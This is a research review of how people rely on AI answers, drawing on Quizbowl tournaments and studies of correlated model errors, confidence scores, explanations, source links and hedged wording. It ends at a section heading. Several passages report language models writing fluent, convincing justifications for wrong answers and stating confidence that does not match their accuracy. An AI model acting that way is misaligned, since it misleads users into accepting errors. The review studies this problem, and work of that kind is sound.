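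- If they give the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20, they agree on 52 questions, and an agreed answer is right only 77% of the time.

The machines are equally accurate in both cases, so a team could not work out from their accuracy how much their agreement is worth.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On a set of 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set, most of whose questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

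Models were more likely to share mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same design. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Models may therefore become more accurate without becoming more useful as a check on each other.

Quizbowl questions have no list of options, so two programs are less likely to give the same wrong answer by chance. But a misleading clue can still lead both to the same mistake, and many of the tournament programs were built on the same models. Of the eight programs that answered bonuses, six used at least one OpenAI model. Two relied only on GPT-4o and another two only on GPT-4o-mini. A team that drafted both GPT-4o programs would have received two answers from the same model, produced with different instructions, and could not have known this because players saw only nicknames.

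When one model repeats an answer, that is also weak evidence that the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 people who each asked OpenAI's models difficult science and mathematics questions 50 times. On the four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, but 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall, and 36% of its consistent answers were wrong. In a smaller exploratory test, Ding found that some OpenAI and Anthropic models gave the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

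Adding machines does not necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so that option could easily win the vote.

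A person who knows something about the subject has an advantage over a vote among the machines, because they can reject an answer that several machines gave if they have one good reason to. In the tournaments, players who relied on their own knowledge picked the right answer about 91% of the time, but the machines disagreed with each other in most of these cases. It is less clear how well players would resist a wrong answer that the machines agreed on, because there were at most 62 cases where the team was right and the machines might have agreed on a wrong answer.

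### Comparing confidence scores from different machines

When two machines disagreed, teams that based their choice on confidence were right 6 times out of 11 (54.5%), which Gor and colleagues describe as barely better than chance. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Teams also seem to have turned to confidence scores when they had little else to go on, so these questions may have been unusually hard.

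There is still good reason to be wary of such comparisons, because each builder chose their own way to calculate the machine's confidence score. A score of 93% from one program and 87% from another are therefore on different scales.

Suppose RodeRunner is right on 65% of the answers it gives with 93% confidence, and Magicarp is right on 85% of those it gives with 87% confidence. A team that knew this would side with Magicarp on the nitrogen question even if it had no idea of the answer. Each machine's confidence could still help a team decide when to trust that machine, for example if RodeRunner is right more often at 93% than at 70%.

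Gor and colleagues recommend putting all machines' confidence scores on a common scale. The organisers could test every machine on the same questions and replace each confidence score with the share of answers at that level that were right. Doing this well would require many questions. The organisers tested the machines on 80 bonus questions before the tournaments, which would have averaged only eight questions in each of ten confidence bands. In a band of eight, one extra mistake would change the accuracy by more than 12 percentage points.

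A common scale for confidence scores would help most when the machines disagree, which is when teams had the greatest difficulty. Of the 39 under-reliance mistakes, 36 happened when the machines disagreed and 3 when they agreed. Better confidence scores may still bring only modest gains. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing an AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and machines performed together, but that result averages over many experiments, most of which had only one machine and so no scores to compare.

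### Did teams get better with practice?

Gor and colleagues tracked how often teams adopted a correct AI answer when one was available (utilisation) and how often they picked the right answer when the machines disagreed (discernment). Both improved over the rounds, especially on the hardest questions, where discernment rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. The share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18%. The researchers argue that teams must have learned to tell good answers from bad ones, since picking a machine at random would have left discernment near 50%.

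However, the starting figure of 27.1% is strangely low, much worse than teams would have done by tossing a coin. Either something about the early questions misled them, or the figure was low partly by chance, in which case some improvement was likely even without learning. The last figure is also uncertain, because it is 75.0% in one version of the paper and 87.5% in the conference version. These are six and seven out of eight, so a single answer might account for the difference.

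Other things changed between rounds. Some themes were much harder for machines than others. Teams also drafted new AI teammates as they learned which ones were good, so they may have received better advice without getting better at judging it. In the playoffs, losing teams were eliminated, so the more successful teams answered the later questions.

The organisers could test whether players get better at judging individual answers by giving the themes to different teams in different orders and keeping each team's machines the same throughout. Each session lasted only about two hours, so even a clear improvement would not show whether players keep improving over several weeks or start to accept the machines' answers with less thought.

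## Do explanations and sources help people spot a wrong answer

Teams in the 2025 tournaments seldom based their choices on the explanations that came with the machines' answers. In principle, explanations could help much more, because a player who doesn't know the answer could still notice a mistake in the machine's reasoning. To help in this way, an explanation has to make people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. If it makes them more likely to accept both, they will follow the machine more often without judging its answers any better.

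### Why a convincing explanation can be weak evidence

How far an explanation should change a reader's mind depends on how often wrong answers come with an equally convincing one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, puts this in terms of odds, meaning the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong answers with a convincing explanation)

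Suppose a machine is right 60% of the time, and 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones come with a convincing explanation. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that an answer is right to only 63%. If only 30% of the wrong answers came with one, it would raise the chance to 82%.

Language models can write fluent explanations for both right and wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, took 12 factual questions with two possible answers each. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to explain why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong one was, and it produced an explanation each time. They then had 308 people rate on a seven-point scale how well each response justified its answer. Without an explanation or sources, right answers averaged 2.58 and wrong ones 2.81. With an explanation, right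 answers averaged 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51.

The explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% when the answer was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that people with little time or knowledge judge an explanation by surface features such as fluency, which language models almost always provide.

Readers may also misunderstand what a model's explanation is. Before the experiment, the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine thought its responses showed, at least in part, how it had arrived at its answers. But an explanation is more generated text and may not match the process that produced the answer.

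### Evidence from a search program

Earlier quiz programs could offer explanations that reflected how they actually worked. Feng and Boyd-Graber (*What can AI do for me?*, 2018) paired Quizbowl players with a program that searched Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions for the text most similar to the clues, then gave that text's subject as its answer. The program updated its guess every four words, and the player decided when to buzz and what to answer.

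The screen could show three kinds of help:

- the program's ten best guesses, each with a score
- passages from the texts behind its top guess, which the researchers called evidence
- highlighting on the words in the question that matched those texts

For each question, the player saw a random combination of these, or none. The researchers analysed 1,983 answers from 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts and 600 from 30 novices recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

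Without help, the novices buzzed much later than the experts. With help, they buzzed about as early as the experts but were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that the novices trusted the program too much, while the experts could ignore its bad suggestions. Highlighting improved the experts' accuracy most, while evidence improved the novices' most. Showing both together helped the experts further but not the novices, who may have had too much to read while the question was still appearing.

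The comparison has a weakness because the experts competed against each other while the novices played without opponents. The novices had no rival to beat to the buzzer, so their early buzzes look like misplaced trust. But they were doing paid work, and some may have buzzed early to finish sooner.

Evidence helped experts on one question and may have misled them on another. The first question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax in protest at the Mexican-American War. The program displayed a passage about Henry David Thoreau refusing to pay that tax. Three experts who saw the passage correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before the question was half over, while no expert without it answered correctly until 72% of the way through. The other question asked whose book first appeared with a preface by Andreas Osiander titled *Ad Lectorem*. The program correctly guessed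 Copernicus, and its evidence stated that this preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". This supports the guess, but three experts rejected the answer, perhaps because they noticed the word "not" and read no further.

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) argued in *Learning to Explain Selectively* that always showing the same type of explanation is a mistake, and proposed learning which explanations to show for each decision. This improved the performance of both experts and online workers in Quizbowl. But an overall improvement can come entirely from questions the machine gets right, so measuring whether people spot wrong answers requires looking separately at the questions it gets wrong.

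### Explanations compared with search results

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) made that separation in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 online workers to each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. Half the claims were true, and other people had written them to fool readers. One example was the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

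The workers were in five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw, respectively, ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation by GPT-3.5, both, and two GPT-3.5 explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. GPT-3.5 had the same ten paragraphs when it wrote its explanations, and its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

On average, the explanation seemed better. Workers were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Each claim took them about two and a half minutes with the paragraphs and only one minute with the explanation. But the results were very different when GPT-3.5 was wrong.

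| What people saw | People right when GPT-3.5 was right | People right when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Gap in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 33 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 29 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, measures how well people told GPT-3.5's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Each claim is either true or false, so anyone who is wrong when GPT-3.5 is wrong has agreed with it. People who read the explanation agreed with 87% of the right verdicts and 65% of the wrong ones, a gap of 22 points, where perfect judgment would give a gap of 100.

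The explanation helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, since the gap in agreement between the two was only 10 points with no help. But it also raised agreement with wrong verdicts from 51% to 65%, so people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who read nothing. The paragraphs improved people's judgment without this harm. With only 16 people per group, the differences between gaps of 29, 30 and 33 points could easily be due to chance.

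Whether people should read the explanation or the paragraphs depends on how often the machine is right. If the machine is right with probability a, and people behave as they did in the experiment, the explanation gives higher accuracy when

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a),

which is true when a is above about 70%. GPT-3.5's 78% was above this threshold. But a person who simply copied all of GPT-3.5's verdicts would also have been right 78% of the time, slightly more often than any of the five groups. By the same kind of calculation, reading the paragraphs and making up one's own mind is better than copying only if the machine is right less than 72% of the time. These thresholds assume that people would be equally good at spotting a stronger model's mistakes, which may be harder or easier to notice.

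Checking the explanation against the paragraphs didn't solve the problem either, partly because both could be missing the same facts. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed. On these claims, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 68%, compared with 80% on the rest, and people who had the paragraphs also did much worse.

### Arguments for both sides

Showing arguments for both sides removes the machine's verdict, so people have to weigh the arguments themselves. When GPT-3.5's single explanation was wrong, showing both sides instead raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56%. When it was right, showing both sides lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73%. At these rates, showing both sides is better only if the machine is right less than 60% of the time.

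One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, with 2,326. The argument for the claim repeated this ranking, while the argument against it gave his correct ranking, fifth. Some readers chose wrongly because they didn't know baseball records and had no other way to decide between two confident statements.

Readers did better when GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the wrong side. In about 27% of cases, they based their decision on the two arguments reaching the same conclusion. For example, one claim mentioned the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, but GPT-3.5 wrote in both arguments that there was more than one. Readers would get less of this help from models that argue better for false claims. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o could already justify wrong answers well enough to earn the same ratings as right ones.

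### Links that most people never open

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of links to sources. Each of the 308 participants answered eight questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Theta was right on four, but participants did not know this and never learned which answers were right. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the internet themselves.

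| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial had answered correctly, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The changes between rows are therefore more informative than the gaps between agreement with right and wrong answers.

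Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. The second increase is small enough to be due to chance, but the results show no sign that explanations helped people reject wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers by about 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, making them the only addition that clearly helped people reject wrong answers.

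People got the most answers right with links alone, at 52.6%, partly because Theta was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right more than about 57% of the time, they would do better with both links and an explanation.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source, and participants opened one in only 26% of the cases where they could have. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no links. Those who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the researchers found that all the sources were real and relevant and tended to be accurate.

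Participants chose whether to open a link, so those who did may have been more careful people. Links also seem to have helped when nobody opened them. People with links rejected about 49 more wrong answers than expected from the rate without links, and about 22 of those came from cases where the links stayed closed. This could be chance, or the links may have reminded people that the answer needed checking.

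The benefit might disappear with worse sources. Earlier studies found that popular AI search tools often gave sources that did not support their statements, and that ChatGPT sometimes invented references. Kim and colleagues point out that bad links could even make a wrong answer look more trustworthy to readers who never open them.

### Contradictions in plain sight

Readers can sometimes spot a wrong answer without checking a source, because the explanation contradicts it. In a study by Si and colleagues, this was the most common way people saw through a wrong explanation, at 41% of such cases. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave in the Bronx. One reader remarked that the explanation seemed to agree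 with the claim.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers also contained contradictions. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Another was that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but its explanation listed 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

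People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions seem to have helped, but only three questions had them, so the difference may come from the questions themselves. Even with the evidence against an answer on the screen, people usually accepted it. Comparing 64% with 83% is quick, but people have to think of doing it. Kim and colleagues suggest having software detect and highlight contradictions.

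As models improve, they may contradict themselves less often, which would give readers fewer chances to spot a wrong answer. More of the remaining mistakes would then come with consistent explanations, and people in this experiment found those mistakes the hardest to reject.

### Which explanations experienced players chose

Most participants in these two experiments had little knowledge to check an explanation against. Quizbowl players often have some, and in the tournaments they could also compare explanations from two AIs. In round four of the online tournament, an AI called Magicarp gave the same answer as its human teammates, with 95% confidence, while their other AI, System 1, gave a different answer with 80% confidence. After reading both explanations, one player told the others, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", because System 1 had referred to the wording of the question. The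 team switched to System 1's answer, which was correct.

The team had overruled both its own first guess and the more confident machine. Teams in this position usually kept their wrong answer.

Gor and colleagues then looked for features that set good explanations apart from popular ones. They measured 57 features of each explanation, including its length, its readability, whether it contained quotation marks, and how closely its wording matched the question. GPT-4o rated eight of them, such as how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question. The researchers tested how well each feature, on its own, predicted whether the AI's answer was right and which of two explanations went with the answer players chose.

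| Feature of the explanation | What it predicted | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the question (GPT-4o's rating) | The answer was right | 76% |
| Use of specific clues as evidence (GPT-4o's rating) | The answer was right | 74% |
| Coherent reasoning (GPT-4o's rating) | The answer was right | 72% |
| Quotation marks | Players chose the answer | 70% |
| Meaning similar to the question | Players chose the answer | 66% |
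| Words shared with the question | Players chose the answer | 63% |

Quotation marks and similar wording were only weak signs that an answer was right. The researchers conclude that players relied on surface features. They also conclude that only one feature, the use of specific clues as evidence, was among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices.

This conclusion calls for caution, partly because the two sets of percentages have different baselines. AI answers were right about 59% of the time, so predicting "right" every time would be about 59% accurate, while guessing which of two explanations players chose would be 50% accurate. Relative to these baselines, a score of 76% for correctness is no more impressive than 70% for choice.

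GPT-4o's ratings may also predict correctness partly because GPT-4o was good at trivia. If it knew the answer to a question, it could have given a low rating for understanding to any explanation that defended a different answer. A player who doesn't know the answer could not get the same benefit by reading the explanation more carefully.

The data also don't show that quotation marks persuaded anyone. Teams usually chose an answer because the machines agreed on it or because the players knew something about the subject, and the analysis then looked at the explanation that came with that answer. Each AI system also had its own writing style. If a system that teams had learned to trust used many quotations, quotation marks would predict players' choices even if nobody paid attention to them.

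The evidence that players favoured explanations with specific clues is weaker than their place on both lists suggests. In their appendix, Gor and colleagues report that the features rated by GPT-4o, including the use of clues, predicted players' choices with only 44% to 58% accuracy, which is at best slightly better than a coin toss.

### When checking is cheap enough

Gor and colleagues recommend that explanations refer to specific clues in the question instead of offering abstract reasoning. They report that teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation referred to such clues. This is again a correlation. Systems that used the clues well were also right more often, so players may have switched because they recognised the right answer. The researchers call for experiments that randomly vary the quality of explanations.

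A better reason for the recommendation is that it makes checking cheap. The expected gain from checking an answer is roughly

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check leads to the right answer × points at stake.

A bonus part is worth 10 points. If the machine is wrong 40% of the time and a check corrects half of its mistakes, each check gains 2 points on average. If the machine is wrong only 5% of the time, the same check gains a quarter of a point. A check is therefore worth less effort when the machine is more accurate, even though each mistake still loses the same number of points.

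Reading ten paragraphs instead of an explanation took people an extra minute and a half per claim, and people who opened Theta's links spent about a minute longer on the question. Few people would spend that extra time for a quarter of a point. A quizbowl team, by contrast, has just heard the clues and can see at once whether the machine has used them correctly. For example, a player who remembered the two atomic numbers only had to average them to catch RodeRunner's mistake on the nitrogen question.

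An explanation can still cite a real clue in support of a wrong answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered "Zora Neale Hurston" to the Alice Walker question, and an explanation could have accurately cited Walker's trip to Eatonville. A player could easily confirm that the clue was in the question, but would also have to notice that the question was about the visitor. And if all AI systems learned to quote the question, quotations would no longer help players tell right answers from wrong ones.

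The most useful explanation would therefore name the clue and state the fact that connects it to the answer. A player who knows that fact, or can work it out in a few seconds, can catch a mistake they would miss in a fluent paragraph. Players who know nothing about the subject can check only the machine's logic and arithmetic. To test whether such explanations help, researchers could randomly attach different explanations to the same AI answers and count how often players accept right and wrong answers.

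## How a machine's stated confidence changes what people believe

A chatbot usually answers without giving a probability, so readers have to judge from its wording how likely it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well readers do this by comparing readers' estimates with the probabilities that language models assigned to their own answers.

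### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen letter, relative to the other letters. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

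The researchers then gave 122 people 40 questions each, with one model's answer and explanation. The readers estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own probability.

Steyvers and colleagues defined two gaps between readers and the model. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well readers and the model tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

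| | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

On trivia, readers' calibration was only about 2 percentage points worse than the model's, but the discrimination gap was as large as on the other questions, and readers could barely tell which of the model's answers were right. The discrimination gap matters more to a quiz player, who has to decide about one answer at a time.

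The researchers' choice of questions may explain part of the calibration gap. They wanted an even spread of model confidence from low to high, so they included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a larger set of trivia questions but only 63% of the chosen ones, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 63% to 55%. A reader who knew how accurate a model usually was would therefore have expected too much of it here. The choice of questions would not explain why readers were so poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

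Most of the readers were not experts. Those who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a subject were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it (AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others). Experienced quiz players might do better, but the study did not include them as a group.

### Longer answers and matched wording

In a second experiment with 179 other people, the researchers had the models write each answer in nine ways, combining "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" with a long explanation, a short one or none. They varied the wording regardless of the model's actual confidence. On trivia, the long explanations had a median of 95 words and the short ones 24, while an answer with no explanation had about 9.

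Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. Their AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage long, convincing explanations, because developers adjust models to produce the responses people prefer, and people tend to prefer detailed ones.

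Readers were also much more confident when the model said it was sure. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, the researchers kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For trivia, a match was "not sure" at confidence up to 50%, "somewhat sure" from 50% to 60%, and "sure" above 60%.

| Readers' results | Calibration error, default wording | Calibration error, matched wording | AUC, default wording | AUC, matched wording |
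|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. For readers of GPT-3.5, the improvement was smaller when averaged over all the cut-offs tried, with a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649.

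Asking a model to sound unsure could also change its reasoning. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure of the correct option, A, and then answered D. Readers may have reacted to such contradictions as well as to the words "not sure". But the results were similar in a third experiment, where the models reworded their original explanations to sound more or less certain.

Judging the model more accurately did not help people answer more accurately. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time it was the same. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't change this, because people who doubted an answer seldom knew a better one. A Quizbowl team more often knows a better answer, so a warning that the model is unsure could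 help it more.

### Bets after a few confident mistakes

Unlike these readers, quiz players learn which answers were right, so they can change how they treat a machine's confidence as the game goes on. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied such changes with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the result. The researchers invented questions with fictional premises so that nobody could know the answers or look them up.

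The AI was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A control group saw only answers like these. Another group saw ten of them, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones.

Bets averaged 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that saw the five confident mistakes. The control group judged 89% of answers correctly, compared with 78% for the other group. The researchers also varied the number of confident mistakes.

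| Confident mistakes | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

After the AI made five confident mistakes, people's ability to tell when it was right had almost recovered by the last 20 questions, but they still bet less money on its answers. The drop in bets after a single mistake was small enough to be due to chance.

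The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI. People bet on their own judgment, even when they judged the AI to be wrong, so a low bet may reflect doubt about their ability to tell whether the AI was right. They also bet cautiously throughout. Gains and losses were equal, so someone who judges 90% of answers correctly would earn an average of 8 cents per question by always betting the maximum, twice what the group with five mistakes earned.

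People also earned less when the AI had too little confidence. When it gave five right answers with only 10% to 40% confidence, their bets fell less than after five confident mistakes, but their earnings fell almost as much. They earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents after the confident mistakes and 5.2 cents in the control group.

Distrust also spread between subjects. In another version, the AI answered both trivia and mathematics questions but made confident mistakes in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. A quiz team that reacted the same way to mistakes about music would also be less willing to use the machine's answers about literature, even if those answers were as good as before.

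The AI's normal confidence scores were not calibrated by the usual definition, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call them that. Every normal answer given with 70% confidence was right, and every one given with 40% confidence was wrong. The scores were useful because they separated right answers from wrong ones. Accepting answers with at least 45% confidence and rejecting the rest would have led to the correct judgment about 91% of the time, which is about how well the control groups did. With immediate feedback, people can evidently learn what a machine's scores mean even if the scores are inaccurate.

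The game took less than seven minutes on average, so the results don't show whether the distrust would last until another day.

### High confidence, low confidence and the advice people accept

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues measured the resulting mistakes in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people without help got only about 26% right.

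On eight puzzles, the AI expressed high confidence when its advice was right and low confidence when it was wrong. On seven, it did the reverse, and on the other five it expressed medium confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched the quality of its advice, and by only 2 points when it was reversed.

The next table shows how many times people made each mistake for every time they avoided it. A value above 1 means people made the mistake more often than they avoided it.

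| AI's stated confidence | Over-reliance: giving up a right answer for wrong advice | Under-reliance: staying wrong despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

If these figures are simple ratios, people gave up a right answer about 32% of the time when the AI was wrong with high confidence, and 12% when its confidence was low. They failed to use correct advice about 35% of the time when the AI's confidence was high, and 86% when it was low. Low confidence therefore reduced the harm from bad advice but led people to reject most of the good advice.

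Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when the AI's confidence was miscalibrated, even though nobody told them. But people who simply followed the labels would have made the same mistakes without noticing the miscalibration, because miscalibrated labels always showed low confidence for right advice and high confidence for wrong advice.

All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and labels. The puzzles with reversed labels may have been harder or had more tempting wrong answers. This may be why over-reliance was lower at medium confidence than at low confidence, which is hard to explain by the labels alone.

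### Confidence that people infer

People also judge how confident a machine is when it doesn't express confidence in words or numbers. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) asked people to watch another person and a robot make choices, and to rate how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. In the first of seven experiments, 113 people watched the person and the robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers generated both sets of choices with the same rules, so the person and the robot were equally fast and accurate.

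The robot still seemed more confident, with an average rating of 54.2 against 45.7 for the person. Faster choices also seemed more confident, especially when the robot made them.

A later experiment used a quiz about which of two countries had the larger population. All the answers and response times came from human players, but the researchers attributed half of them to an algorithm. Observers again thought the algorithm was more confident, and took fast answers as a sign of confidence. They did not see significantly more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, perhaps because many of them didn't know the populations.

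A machine's record can have the same effect. In the last experiment, people first saw one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54%. The researchers then made both 65% accurate and stopped telling people which choices were right. People still saw the algorithm that had done better before as more confident. A quiz team could make the same mistake with a machine that started well on easy questions.

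Response speed is an unreliable sign of a machine's confidence. A human player who answers slowly may be struggling, but a program may be slow only because it consults two models instead of one. In an experiment reported by Washington Square News (2026), 240 people rated slower chatbot responses as more useful and intelligent than faster ones with identical content. A delay could therefore make a machine seem less sure of its answer but more thoughtful.

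### "I'm not sure, but"

A machine can express doubt in words instead of leaving people to infer it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of doing so in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. Members of the same group later studied explanations and links. The 2024 experiment asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants had no AI, while the others saw answers from an invented search system that was right on four of the eight. Participants could also use any other source, including the internet.

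One group saw answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

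Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. Because the system was right on exactly half the questions, the figures imply that these hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 15 points and barely changed agreement with right ones.

This is surprising because the researchers had added the hedges at random, so hedged answers were as likely to be right as plain ones. The hedges probably helped by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, people searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. Their accuracy was about the same on hedged answers (75.7%) and plain ones (73.6%), so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer.

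Checking was a good policy in this experiment. Nearly all of the people without an AI searched the internet, and that group was right slightly more often than any group with an AI. Quiz players cannot search during a game, so they could not respond to a random hedge by checking the answer, and it might only make them reject good answers. A hedge is useful to them only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

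People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again. Their average rating was 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for general hedges. A company that wants people to return to its chatbot may therefore have a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though that wording helped users most.

Small differences in wording can matter. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on an answer after reading different phrases.

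| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is large for phrases that mean almost the same thing. All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so part of this gap may be chance. Even so, a model that uses such phrases interchangeably could change people's decisions even when its confidence stays the same.

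Models could use hedges more consistently if developers knew how much confidence each phrase conveys. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used a language model to phrase the same answers at five levels, from high confidence to a refusal to reply. People annotated the phrases, and the paper used the results to compare how different models express confidence.

### What better calibration can repair

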